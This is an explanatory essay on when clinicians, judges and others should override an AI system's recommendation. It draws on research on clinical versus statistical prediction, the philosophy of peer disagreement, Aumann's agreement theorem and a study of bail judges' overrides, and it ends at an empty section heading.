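# When a person should override an AI recommendation: new evidence, confidence, seniority and fluent answers

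## What it means to override a recommendation

Hospitals, courts, banks and employers use software that recommends a decision but leaves a person to make it. When that person disagrees with the recommendation, they have to follow or override it without yet knowing which is right. Psychologists were studying this choice long before chatbots existed, mostly by comparing a simple formula with a psychiatrist or counsellor.

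Suppose a hospital has an AI system that estimates how likely a patient is to relapse after going home. It puts one patient's risk at 5% and recommends discharge. Three people on the ward object. A nurse has just learned that the patient's only carer has left. A senior doctor, who has read the same chart the system used, feels certain that the patient will relapse. A colleague makes an eloquent case for keeping him in hospital that is hard to rebut but contains no new facts.

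All three want the patient to stay, and all three will feel they were right if he goes home and relapses. But they have given the ward very different reasons for keeping him, and describing the difference requires a few terms.

### The terms

A *recommendation* is a choice, score or forecast from an AI system that a person may accept or reject. The hospital's system gives both a forecast (a 5% risk of relapse) and a choice (discharge), and a person can disagree with the choice while accepting the forecast. If the forecast is sound, about five in every hundred patients with the same inputs will relapse, so a single relapse after a discharge doesn't show that the advice was bad.

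An *override* is a person's decision to act differently from what the system recommends. If the system recommends discharging a patient, keeping the patient one more night while a social worker makes some calls is an override, even if everyone on the ward thinks of it as waiting. A doctor who disagrees with the recommendation but signs the discharge papers has not overridden it.

*Private information* is anything that helps predict the outcome and that the system did not take into account. The whole ward may know that the carer has left, but this is still private information because the 5% does not reflect it. The system presumably has no data on which football team the patient supports, but that is not private information because it does not help predict relapse. The patient's age may well help predict relapse, but if the system has already used it, the doctor gains nothing by considering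 it again.

The *default* is whichever judgement, the system's or the person's, stands unless someone gives a sufficient reason against it. An obvious way to choose the default is by *track record*, meaning how often a source has been right on cases of the same kind, checked against outcomes. Both conditions are easy to overlook. A doctor with thirty years of good diagnoses has no track record at forecasting relapse until somebody compares her forecasts with what happened to the patients. Likewise, a system that did well at another hospital, with other patients, has no track record at this one.

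### Scoring models and chatbots

How much private information a person can have depends on the kind of system. A fixed scoring model calculates a number from a set list of inputs, such as age, diagnosis and earlier admissions, using the same rule for every patient. Anything that helps predict relapse but isn't on the list is private information, even if it is written in the patient's notes. If the list has no entry about carers, the nurse's news cannot affect the 5% figure, and she can act on it only by overriding. If there is such an entry, it is now out of date. She should correct it and run the model again, after which she may no longer need to override.

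A chatbot uses a language model to answer free text, so the nurse can type that the carer has left and ask again. If the chatbot now recommends keeping the patient in, the disagreement is over. If it still recommends discharge, the disagreement is about how much the carer's absence matters, and her case for overriding it is harder to make. She may still have a case, because the information she added may not have affected the answer.

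This flexibility has drawbacks. The senior doctor can type that he is certain, and the colleague can paste in his whole argument. If the answer then changes, the ward staff will have learned very little, since neither doctor has added anything about the patient. A track record is also harder to establish. With the scoring model, a hospital can apply the same rule to last year's patients and count how often it was right. A chatbot's answer depends on how the person words the question and what they think to include, so a record built up with one way of asking may not hold for another.

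### Clinical and statistical prediction

Fixed scoring dates from about the 1920s, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois Parole Board to predict which men would offend again after release. Recht (2025) describes his simple method in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, a reappraisal of the research that followed. Burgess scored each man 0 or 1 on 21 factors, including age, type of offence and whether he had ever held a job, then added up the scores. One of the 68 men with at least 16 factors in their favour offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

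Burgess also compared his tally with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists, using the records of 1,000 men who had come before the board. The first psychiatrist was right about 85% of the men he judged unlikely to violate parole, and the second was right about 80%. They were right about 30% and 51% of the men they judged likely to violate it. With a cutoff of ten favourable factors, the tally scored 86% and 51%, roughly equal to the better psychiatrist on each measure. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the tally gave a forecast for every man.

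Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gathered about twenty comparisons of this kind in his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He used "clinical prediction" to mean a specialist's informal forecast, made in the head from the facts of a case. Statistical prediction uses the rates at which things happened in similar cases. Meehl limited the comparison to questions with a short list of possible answers, where both methods use the same data and are judged by their average performance over many cases. Within those limits, he found that the statistical method was seldom worse and often much better. He never proposed to do away with clinicians, though Recht notes that many readers thought he had. He thought clinicians indispensable for open-ended questions, and he expected that someone would still have to observe the patient and record the data the formula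 needed.

Many clinicians objected that every patient is unique. The psychologist Gordon Allport had already made this argument in 1942. He said that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, it does not follow that this delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so. He is either certain to offend again or certain not to, and someone who knew all the causes in his life could say which. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill replied in 1952 that if past patients offer no guide to the present one, the doctor's experience is as useless as the statistician's table, since experience also consists of past patients. Hill's reply seems right, but it still allows Allport the smaller claim that someone may know something about this patient that sets him apart from the others in the table.

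Later reviews supported Meehl's conclusion. In 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues published *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) covering human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction, which means combining data by any fixed, formal procedure, was about 10% more accurate on average and did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Clinicians did about as well in many of the other studies, but by Recht's account of the same meta-analysis, they were substantially better in fewer than 6% of 136 comparisons. Recht also reports a 2006 meta-analysis by Ægisdóttir and colleagues, in which 52% of 48 predictions favoured the statistical method and 10% favoured the clinician. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), an appraisal of Meehl's work that shares its title with his book, also concluded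 that his early verdict had held up.

These findings are about formulas from the last century, so they cannot establish that a particular AI system is more accurate than the staff who use it, but they do make it hard to presume that the staff are better. The nurse on the ward also faces a slightly different question from the one Grove and colleagues studied. They compared two ways of combining data, while she already has the system's answer and wants to know whether to depart from it in this one case.

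### The broken leg

Meehl considered a case in which a person knows something relevant that the statistics leave out. In his example, Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, so an actuarial table (a table of past rates) gives a 90% chance that he will go this Friday. But he has just broken his leg, which the table doesn't take into account. Meehl agreed that anyone who knows about the leg should lower the forecast to nearly zero.

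A little arithmetic shows why such knowledge helps while a hunch, on its own, does harm. One common measure of a forecast, the Brier score, takes the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't) and squares it, so that lower is better. If an event happens at rate *q* in a group of cases that look alike in the data, and a forecaster gives every one of them the probability *p*, the average penalty is

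*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*².

The average penalty is smallest when *p* equals *q*. For Glotz's Fridays, a forecaster who always says 90% has an average penalty of 0.09. Suppose that on some Fridays a friend has a feeling that Glotz will stay in, and says 60%. If the feeling is unrelated to what Glotz does, the friend's average penalty on those Fridays is 0.18, or twice as high. On the Friday when Glotz stays at home with a broken leg, the table's 90% incurs a penalty of 0.81, while a friend who knew about the leg and said zero incurs none.

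Recht generalizes from the first half of this calculation. Once everyone agrees to score forecasts by their average and to treat cases with the same data alike, the best possible forecast for a case is the rate for its group. A method built on past rates will then win almost by definition, as long as the future resembles the past. Recht calls this "metrical determinism" and describes the contest as a rigged game, which may be a little hard on Meehl, who stated his terms openly. The senior doctor and the colleague are in the contest that people tend to lose, because they are working from the same data as the system, unlike the nurse, who has information that was never in the data.

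Real cases seldom offer evidence as strong as a broken leg, where both the injury and its effect on an evening out are beyond dispute. Meehl thought that mental health professionals hardly ever have such strong evidence, so they should hardly ever set aside a valid statistical prediction. The nurse's news falls short of that standard. The carer may have left for good or only for the weekend, a sister may be able to step in, and losing a carer is much less likely to lead to a relapse than a broken leg is to a missed film. Whether the news justifies keeping the patient in hospital depends on how far it raises the 5%.

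At the end of his 1954 book, Meehl imagines a senior clinician who protests that "This one is different", or that this time he is surer, and asks why anyone should care. Meehl says the only rational way to find out is to count how often the clinician's guesses come true when he feels that way. If they still do worse than the actuarial table, the table should stand: "always the actuary will have the final word." The clinician may have noticed something in the patient's manner that he cannot put into words, and the count would show whether his guesses are more accurate when he has that feeling.

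Recht does not accept statistical predictions as final, partly because averages leave out things that matter in a decision about one person's life. He also has a practical reason, which is that populations change. A medical risk score may stop working well within years but stay in use, unaltered, for decades. A nurse who knows that the hospital closed its outpatient clinic last month, after the developers had finished the model, has information the model lacks about every patient on the ward.

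People who are allowed to make exceptions make too many of them. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl warned in their 1989 review, *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*, that when clinicians are free to depart from the statistical conclusion, they spoil more correct answers than they repair wrong ones. This can happen even to people who are good at spotting the system's mistakes. Suppose a system gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases right, and a doctor overrides it in 20 of them. Eight of her overrides correct the system's errors, twice as many as she would have corrected by picking cases at random. The other twelve change answers that were right, so the ward ends up with 76 correct decisions instead of 80.

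She could also accurately describe eight patients whom she saved from a bad recommendation. The twelve mistakes probably felt no different when she made them. A rule against all overrides would have prevented those twelve, but it would also have kept the prediction that Glotz would go to the cinema despite his broken leg. So the ward needs a way to tell real exceptions from imagined ones before the patient goes home.

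## What disagreement with a more reliable source gives you reason to believe

The three objectors see that the system's estimate, 5%, is far below their own. The senior doctor has read the same chart, so the gap is a sign that he may have read it badly. Philosophers call this *higher-order evidence*, which is evidence about how well someone has reasoned rather than about the matter itself. A doctor who realises that he has been awake for thirty hours has the same kind of evidence. His tiredness is a reason to doubt his forecast, but it isn't evidence about whether the patient will relapse.

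Philosophers have mostly asked how far a disagreement should change the beliefs of people who are equally good at the task. The arguments are easier to follow in that case, and most of them also apply when a person disagrees with a more reliable system.

### Disagreement between equals

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, describes two friends who each work out in their heads how to split a restaurant bill. One gets $43 a share and the other $45. They have done this many times and have been right equally often when they disagreed. Neither is tired tonight or has drunk more than the other. Christensen thinks each should treat the two answers as about equally likely. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, calls this the "equal weight view". On this view, someone who counts an adviser as an epistemic peer (roughly, an equal in evidence and judgement) should give the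 adviser's conclusion the same weight as their own.

In another of Christensen's cases, two doctors examine the same patient and read the same records. The first thinks theory A is 65% likely to explain the symptoms, and the second thinks it is 35% likely. If theory A is true, the best treatment is excruciatingly painful. It would be odd for the first doctor to grant that her colleague's 35% is just as well supported as her 65%, and then order that treatment because 65% is her own figure. She has to either think he weighed the evidence badly or move her estimate towards his.

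Christensen holds that she must judge which of them went wrong without relying on the reasoning in dispute. She therefore can't argue that he weighed the evidence badly because it supports 65% and he said 35%. If someone had asked the two doctors beforehand which of them would more likely be wrong if they disagreed, both would have said the chances were even. They already knew that each would have an argument they found convincing, so the fact that she has one now can't change those odds.

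Elga argues that rejecting the equal weight view leads to an absurdity. If the first doctor disagreed with her colleague fifty times and judged, by her own opinion of each case, that he was the one mistaken in thirty-five, she could conclude that she is a much better diagnostician without having checked a single outcome. The senior doctor would be building the same kind of record if he counted each disagreement with the software as one of its errors.

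Christensen allows a person to dismiss some disagreements. If one friend says each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill, the other can stick with $43. But high confidence alone doesn't justify dismissing a disagreement. Christensen imagines someone who is sure, at odds of a million to one, that a friend's lottery ticket has lost. To check, he adds up the numbers printed on it in his head, and the total doesn't match the winning number. If the ticket's owner does the same sum and says it has won, he should lose most of his confidence, because either of them could have made a mistake. The $450 answer is different because comparing a share with the total is far less prone to error than mental arithmetic, and the friend who gave that answer evidently didn't make the comparison.

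A doctor can make similar checks on a ward. If the system's report gives an 84-year-old patient's age as 4, the doctor has a reason to set the estimate aside that doesn't depend on his own forecast. The senior doctor's certainty about the relapse is not such a reason, because it comes from his disputed reading of the chart.

### Two ways to break the tie

The philosopher Thomas Kelly resisted this symmetry in a 2005 passage that Christensen quotes. He asked why a person shouldn't count the other's misjudgement of the evidence as the difference that breaks the tie. Christensen replies that the disagreement is evidence of the other person's mistake, but it is equally evidence of one's own.

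Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, objects that the equal weight view lets people's opinions replace the evidence they are about. Suppose a chart, properly read, supports a 10% risk of relapse, but two equally good doctors both misread it, one saying 60% and the other 80%. If they split the difference, they will settle on 70%, which is all the equal weight view requires of them. Yet two misreadings are hardly a good reason to believe 70%. On Kelly's "total evidence view", what it is rational to believe depends on both what the chart supports and what each doctor concluded from it. A doctor who read it correctly is therefore in a better position than a peer who didn't.

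Kelly's view seems right about who was reasonable, but it is less useful to the senior doctor, because misreading a chart feels much like reading it well. It would let him hold firm if he has read the chart correctly, but that is what he and the system disagree about. If he rereads the chart and gets the same answer, he needs some other way to judge which reading to trust. The obvious one is to compare how often he and the system have each been right before.

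Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that because many philosophers reject the equal weight view, anyone who accepts it should, by its own rule, become less confident in it. This is awkward for a general theory of rational belief, but it need not stop a hospital from applying the rule only to forecasts about patients.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey suggested in 2010 that people can sometimes break a tie with what they know about themselves. Someone splitting a bill usually knows that she is sober, paying attention and not joking, but she can't be as sure of this about her friend. If the friend then says something bizarre, she can reasonably suspect that something is wrong with the friend. Christensen similarly allows in a footnote that a person may notice while working that he is unusually sleepy or alert, which can count for or against him when judging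 who is more likely to have made a mistake.

Self-knowledge helps the senior doctor less. He may know that he slept well and read every page, but he was presumably awake and attentive for most of the cases behind his record, so he has no reason to expect better than his usual accuracy. Software doesn't get drowsy, and someone has to check the file to find out whether it has mixed up two patients with the same surname.

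### When one source is better

Disagreement between equally reliable sources is a special case. Suppose a system and a doctor use the same charts to predict whether each patient will relapse. The system is right in 80 cases out of 100 and the doctor in 70, and their errors are unrelated. They will both be right in 56 cases and both wrong in 6. They will disagree in the other 38, with the system right in 24 and the doctor in 14.

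So when the doctor disagrees, the chance that the system is right falls from 80% to about 63%. The disagreement should make everyone less sure, but the system's answer is still more likely to be right than the doctor's. Unless one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, the doctor has no reason to override the system.

The nurse is in a different position, which a distinction drawn by the philosopher Ned Hall in 2004 helps to describe. A *database expert* deserves deference because she has more information, and an *analyst expert* because she is better at judging what a given body of information supports. If a database expert knows everything the nurse knows and more, the nurse can adopt the expert's opinion. With an analyst expert, the nurse should adopt the opinion the expert would have if she also had the nurse's information. Elga similarly holds that if you trust an adviser's judgement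 completely, you should believe what you expect she would believe "if supplied with your extra evidence".

An AI system can be an analyst expert without being a database expert. Suppose the hospital has records of 1,000 past patients with the same inputs as this one, and 50 of them relapsed. The system's 5% estimate is then right for the group. But 100 of those patients had no carer at home, and 14 of them relapsed, compared with 36 of the 900 who had one. The nurse knows that this patient has no carer. She will say 5% if she treats the system as though it already had that information, but 14% if she applies the same method to patients without a carer.

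She doesn't need to be better than the system at anything to reach 14%. Even if she is hopeless at forecasting relapse, she may know the one fact that changes the forecast. The rule gives the senior doctor and the colleague with the eloquent argument no reason to change the forecast, because neither has extra evidence.

The nurse will rarely have such a table. She will usually have to estimate the new risk herself, and the system is supposed to be better at that kind of judgement. Some systems also draw on a patient's entire record, including years of notes that nobody on the ward has read. The nurse's advantage is real but narrow, because such a system may have more information than she does about almost everything except the carer.

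### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

Linda Zagzebski, a philosopher of knowledge, holds that when someone recognises an authority on a question, the authority's view should replace that person's own reasons instead of being added to them. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) examines what this would mean for software, which it calls "AI Preemptionism". The main argument for this view is that if a source has a reliably better track record than you, you will be right most often by adopting its answers, and mixing in your own reasons will only lower your accuracy.

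When the doctor who is right 70 times in 100 disagrees with the system, he will be 80% confident in its answer if he replaces his view with it, and 63% confident if he combines the two views. Either way, he should usually act on the system's answer, and he would do worse if he always followed his own. The two approaches lead to different actions mainly when a person has a reason that the system has not taken into account. The 80% figure is the system's accuracy on patients in general. It doesn't show how accurate the system is for patients who have just lost a carer, so the track-record argument gives the nurse no reason to disregard her news that a patient has lost one.

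Lange has three objections to replacement, adapted from the debate about human authorities. First, authorities don't know everything, and users of a successful AI system can easily forget this because they may assume it has already taken their reasons into account. Second, people who defer to a bad authority can become stuck with it, and Lange thinks this is worse with AI because it shows no hesitation or self-doubt that might warn them. (That is less true of chatbots, whose answers often contain hedges, though a hedged answer isn't necessarily less reliable.) Third, a doctor who replaces his own reasons with an unexplained output may be left with no reasons at all.

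The first objection matters most for the nurse, because she could easily assume the computer knows about the carer and say nothing. The worry about being left without reasons is more about understanding than accuracy. It may matter a great deal to a doctor who has to explain himself to a family, but it doesn't show that his forecast would have been better.

Lange's alternative is to treat the output as one reason among others. In practice, he says, a user should withhold or revisit deference in any of four situations:

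- the question lies outside the area in which the system has been validated;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise the user defers. The nurse meets the last condition. The senior doctor would meet the third if his record at forecasting relapse were comparable to the system's, but nobody has compiled that record. His colleague meets none of the conditions, even if his speech was good.

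This rule is in some tension with the view behind it. If the output is only one reason among others, the doctor's own reading of the chart should count for something even when none of the four conditions applies, but under the rule it counts for nothing. In practice, then, Lange's position is close to replacement with a list of exceptions. That may be acceptable on a ward, since people are most likely to improve on the system in cases covered by the last exception. The rule also leaves open how far a person should move once an exception applies. Lange (2026) partly addresses this in *Calibrated Epistemic Deference to Conversational AI in Mental Healthcare* by making the weight of an AI output proportional to its demonstrated reliability.

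Lange also thinks few current systems qualify as authorities. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy in its area, ongoing checks, and some way for users to notice when one of the exceptions applies. The argument for deferring by default doesn't apply to systems that lack these.

In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) propose that we stop asking who the authority is. They imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. A hypothetical AI system recommends a full course of blood thinners, but the doctor prefers to monitor the patient without treatment. She has seen that the patient is stable and has heard about earlier bad experiences with these drugs. Pozzi and colleagues suggest that she might partly change her mind in response to the recommendation and prescribe a short course,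 rather than follow or reject it outright.

They trace such disagreements to differences in evidence, in how much weight each piece of evidence gets, or in values, and they think the right response depends on which it is. This distinction is useful on the ward, where the nurse has different evidence and the senior doctor weighs the evidence differently. Two probabilities can be averaged to give a third, but a treatment halfway between two others may be worse than either, so the compromise of a short course is a good choice only if the combined evidence supports it.

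### Asking a second doctor

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a procedure in which the doctor makes a diagnosis and the AI system then gives its own. If the two diagnoses match, nothing more needs to happen. If they conflict, the doctor must get a second opinion from another physician. Kempt and Nagel call this requirement the "rule of disagreement".

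They start from how doctors settle disagreements. Each gives reasons, the other challenges them, and one may change his mind. A diagnostic system, they argue, neither offers reasons of this kind nor responds to them, so a doctor can't dismiss its output without justification but can't argue with it either. They compare this to consulting a colleague with an excellent record who gives a different diagnosis and dies before explaining it. They think we would not let the first doctor adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer share responsibility for it.

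The comparison supports their point about responsibility better than it supports any claim about accuracy. If the dead colleague's record was much better than hers, his unexplained diagnosis may still be the best evidence she has. Since 2021, language models have also made it possible for a doctor to ask a chatbot for its reasons and dispute them. Those reasons may not explain how the chatbot reached its answer, and Pozzi and colleagues warn that explanations of AI outputs can give users a false sense of justification.

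A second doctor can add evidence, though. If the system is right 80% of the time and two doctors are each right 70% of the time, with unrelated errors, then in 1,000 yes-or-no cases the doctors will agree with each other against the system 170 times. They will be right in 98 of those cases, or about 58%. So two independent doctors can justify an override that one could not. But if the second doctor just repeats what the first said, the chance that they are right stays at about 37%. The second doctor should therefore read the chart before hearing what anyone else thinks. On the ward, the colleague who has already taken the senior doctor's side can't provide an independent opinion.

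The same applies to the first doctor. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), a summary of their proposal, Kempt and Nagel worry that doctors will wait for the machine's diagnosis and then reason backwards to match it. They suggest designing the software to respond only to a diagnosis the doctor has already made. They concede that using AI only as a check gives up some of its speed, and that places without doctors may have to do without the rule.

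Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, doubt the rule that a conflict between a doctor and an AI system calls for another physician. They argue that agreement needs justifying too, because the doctor and the system may reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, or by coincidence, and both may be wrong. If a conflict calls for another physician, they argue, so does a match, and then the hospital needs an extra doctor for every case and saves no time.

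Disagreements deserve more attention than agreements, even though agreement doesn't prove an answer right. In the earlier example, where the doctor was right 70 times in 100 and the system 80, they agreed in 62 cases and were both wrong in 6 of those, or about 10%. When they disagreed, the system was wrong 37% of the time. A hospital with few doctors to spare should have most of them review the disagreements. If the doctor and the system tend to make the same mistakes, more than 10% of their agreements will be wrong, and it would be worth checking some of those as well.

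Pozzi and colleagues object on more practical grounds. A clot in the lung needs prompt treatment, so waiting for another doctor may harm the patient, and that doctor may recommend a third treatment. A discharge can usually wait a few hours, but the nurse would still gain little from a second reading of the chart, which doesn't show that the carer has left. She would learn more by phoning the patient's sister.

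### Why ideal reasoners could not stay apart

The nurse's private information explains why her estimate differs from the system's. But in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that, under certain conditions, two people with different information cannot go on disagreeing indefinitely while each allows that the other might know something.

His theorem concerns two people who start with the same *prior*, meaning the same probabilities for everything before either receives private information. Each then learns something and revises those probabilities correctly. Each also knows what sorts of things the other might have learned. Their revised estimates are *common knowledge*, which means that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on without end. Under these conditions the two estimates must be equal, even if neither person has revealed what they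 learned.

Suppose, for example, that a pharmacist on the ward knows whether the patient has been collecting his medicine, and the nurse knows about the carer. Both have seen this breakdown of the 1,000 past patients, but neither knows the other's fact about this patient.

| Carer | Medicine | Patients | Relapses | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At home | Collected | 720 | 18 | 2.5% |
| At home | Not collected | 180 | 18 | 10% |
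| Gone | Collected | 80 | 6 | 7.5% |
| Gone | Not collected | 20 | 8 | 40% |

The nurse knows that the carer has gone and estimates 14% from the last two rows. The pharmacist knows that the patient has collected his medicine and estimates 3% from the first and third rows. They then tell each other only these figures. The nurse infers that the medicine has been collected, because the pharmacist would otherwise have said 13%. The pharmacist infers that the carer has gone, because the nurse would otherwise have said 4%. Both now use the third row and say 7.5%.

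Two people who learn each other's estimates don't always settle on a figure between them. If the patient had not collected his medicine, the nurse would still have said 14% and the pharmacist 13%. Splitting the difference would give 13.5%, but once each had worked out what the other knew, both would say 40%. The equal weight view, which recommends splitting the difference, was meant for people with the same evidence and can go badly wrong when their evidence differs.

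The general result can be proved by grouping all the cases that the nurse and pharmacist's common knowledge leaves open in two ways. The nurse's final estimate is *q* and the pharmacist's is *r*. When the cases are grouped by what the nurse might have learned, her estimate must be *q* in every group, because it is common knowledge that *q* is her estimate. The relapse rate is then *q* in every group, and so *q* overall. When the same cases are grouped by what the pharmacist might have learned, the same argument shows that the overall rate is *r*. Both are the overall rate for the same cases, so *q* equals *r*.

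Two ideal reasoners with the same prior can start out with different estimates because they have different private information. Private information can't explain why they still differ once those estimates are common knowledge, because each has already adjusted for whatever the other's estimate reveals.

Two people can agree on a probability without learning everything the other knows, so people on a ward are usually better off exchanging facts than estimates. Suppose a patient will react badly if he has taken exactly one of two drugs, and he is as likely as not to have taken each. The nurse knows whether he took the first, and the pharmacist knows whether he took the second. Whatever they know, each will put the chance of a reaction at 50%, so they agree at once and learn nothing from each other. If they had shared what they knew about the drugs, they would have known for certain whether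 he would react.

Nearly all of Aumann's conditions fail between a person and an AI system. Their priors may differ, because the developers may have built the model from patients at another hospital. The nurse often can't tell what figure the system would have given with other inputs, so she can't infer the information behind its 5% as she did with the pharmacist's 3%. Neither she nor a chatbot is likely to revise probabilities perfectly.

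The theorem does not justify the senior doctor's disagreement, because he has no private information that could explain even the initial gap between his estimate and the model's. Two perfect reasoners with the same prior and the same chart would have agreed from the start. So either his background assumptions differ from the model's, or one of the two estimates is mistaken. If he believes that patients at this hospital relapse more often than those in the model's data, he should say so, because somebody can check that.

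The nurse can't have the same exchange with a fixed scoring model that she had with the pharmacist, because her 14% has no effect on the model's 5%. If the screen still shows 5% after she has told the whole ward about the carer, that gives her no reason to doubt her news.

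## Setting the default from the record of past overrides

In most disagreements on the ward, a doctor will read the same chart as the system and come to a different view, with no new information, such as a missing carer, to explain the difference. The hospital can decide in advance whose judgement stands in these cases by looking at how earlier disagreements turned out.

To set the default, the hospital should look at how often the doctor's past overrides were right. Separate track records for the doctor and the system are not enough, because a doctor who is right less often than the system may still choose well when to override it. In a yes-or-no decision where both kinds of mistake do about the same harm, overriding helps when more than half of the overrides are right. The doctor who corrected eight errors in twenty overrides would have needed to correct at least eleven for overriding to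 help.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of risk tools in criminal courts, separates three questions: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than an unaided judge, and how it affects judges' decisions once they have it. A tool can predict better than judges without changing their decisions, because they may ignore it. To set a default, the hospital also needs to know whether people who can override the tool decide better than the tool would alone.

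### Which past cases to count

If the hospital counts every override since the system arrived, it will have plenty of cases, but they may mix surgery with psychiatry and include forecasts from software the supplier has since replaced. Counting only this doctor's overrides for men over seventy with this diagnosis may leave three cases. If eight of 20 overrides were right, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. If 80 of 200 were right, the range narrows to roughly 33% to 47%, which is enough to conclude that the overrides do harm.

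The hospital should therefore start by separating cases by the differences most likely to affect whether the person or the AI is right, and ignore other differences until it has more cases. It shouldn't mix forecasts of different outcomes, such as relapse within a month and relapse within a year. It also shouldn't mix versions of the system, or patients from before and after the outpatient clinic closed.

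A supplier's accuracy score is a poor substitute for this count. If 5% of patients relapse, software that predicts no relapse for anyone will be right 95% of the time. Researchers often prefer the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who goes on to reoffend or relapse than to a randomly chosen person who doesn't. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect tool would get 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six American pretrial tools whose AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73.

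AUC depends only on the order in which a tool ranks people. Suppose every patient at this hospital is twice as likely to relapse as the developers' patients were. The system could still have the same AUC, but the patients it puts at 5% would have a 10% risk. The hospital would notice only if it checked *calibration*, how closely stated probabilities match actual rates. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, very few validation studies of court tools report it. They conclude that the evidence is too weak to show which tools are most reliable, or how any of them would perform outside the place where researchers tested it.

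Results about people may not transfer either. In a 2018 experiment by Dressel and Farid, members of the public predicted reoffending fairly well compared with the commercial tool COMPAS. But they learned after each answer whether they had been right, which judges don't. People did considerably worse in later experiments without that feedback. Participants in such experiments also get a short list of relevant facts, while a judge has to find them among police reports and victims' statements.

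A person's record also depends on whether they saw the recommendation before deciding. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studies bail judges who received recommendations in some cases and not in others. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. So if a doctor made her past decisions with the system's 5% on her screen, they can't show how well she forecasts alone. They can still show whether her overrides helped, because she will see the system's figure next time too.

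The period a record covers can also matter. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a study in *AEA Papers and Proceedings*, found that bail judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before an election. They went back to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. A record from those weeks alone would misrepresent how these judges usually use the tool.

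### The outcomes nobody sees

Right and wrong overrides are hard to count because the hospital sees only the outcome of the doctor's choice. If she sends a patient home when the system recommended keeping him in, the hospital can find out whether he relapsed. But if she keeps him in when the system recommended discharge, nobody will learn what would have happened at home. She may remember him as a patient she saved, even though the records can't show whether she did.

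Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The hospital can't solve it by assuming that the patients she kept in would have relapsed as often as discharged patients with the same score. That would assume she noticed nothing useful about them, and the hospital is trying to find out whether she did. If she did, the patients she kept in were at higher risk than their scores suggested.

Courts have the same difficulty, because no one can observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date or committed a crime if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) estimated these missing outcomes for bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. They first took the most cautious approach, calculating the results once as if every detained defendant would have behaved well and once as if every one would have behaved badly. Depending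 on the assumption, from 0% to 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

### How the bail study worked

The city's algorithm gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of failing to appear in court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It based them on facts such as age at first arrest, earlier convictions and pending charges. It recommended detention for defendants with the highest score for a new arrest and release for the rest, sometimes with regular check-ins. Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020, divided among 62 judges. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

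Bail decisions suit this kind of study because the law gives judges a single aim, which is to release most people while limiting *pretrial misconduct* (failures to appear and new arrests before the case ends). A judge passing sentence may also be considering punishment and deterrence, so a decision that looks like a bad forecast may instead reflect those aims.

Judges also differ in how strict they are, which can look like skill. Suppose one judge releases 900 of every 1,000 defendants, and 14% of those released commit misconduct. Another releases 700, and 11% do. The second judge's rate is lower, but perhaps only because she released fewer people. Suppose also that the algorithm's rate would have been 14.5% if it had released the 900 defendants with the lowest scores, and 10% if it had released the 700 with the lowest scores. Then the first judge chose better than the algorithm, and the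 second chose worse.

Angelova and colleagues made this comparison for each judge. If *M* is the misconduct rate among the people a judge released, and *A* is the rate the algorithm would have had with the same number released, the effect of her discretion is

Δ = *M* − *A*.

A judge who follows the algorithm's ranking but is stricter or more lenient than its designers gets a Δ of zero. A positive Δ means she was worse than the algorithm at telling who was risky.

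The court's records give *M* directly, but *A* has to be estimated because it includes people whom the algorithm would have released and the judge detained. The researchers estimated it using the court's rota. Judges rotated through day and night shifts, so among people arrested at the same time and place, the assignment of defendants to judges was close to random. Different judges therefore saw similar groups of defendants, and some released many more of them than others did.

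If one judge released every defendant with a score below some cutoff, the misconduct rate among them would show how risky the whole group was. That rate would also apply to other judges' defendants below the cutoff, because the judges saw similar groups. Where no judge released everyone below the cutoff, the researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate, fitted a line and extended it to a release rate of 100%. This gave a misconduct rate of 13.8% for defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing. The researchers repeated this at other cutoffs to find the algorithm's misconduct rate at each judge's own release rate.

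The method assumes that the line stays straight beyond the judges in the data. The line didn't have to extend far, because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score. In one check, the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for the best and worst possible outcomes beyond that. They still found that at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

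### What the judges' overrides achieved

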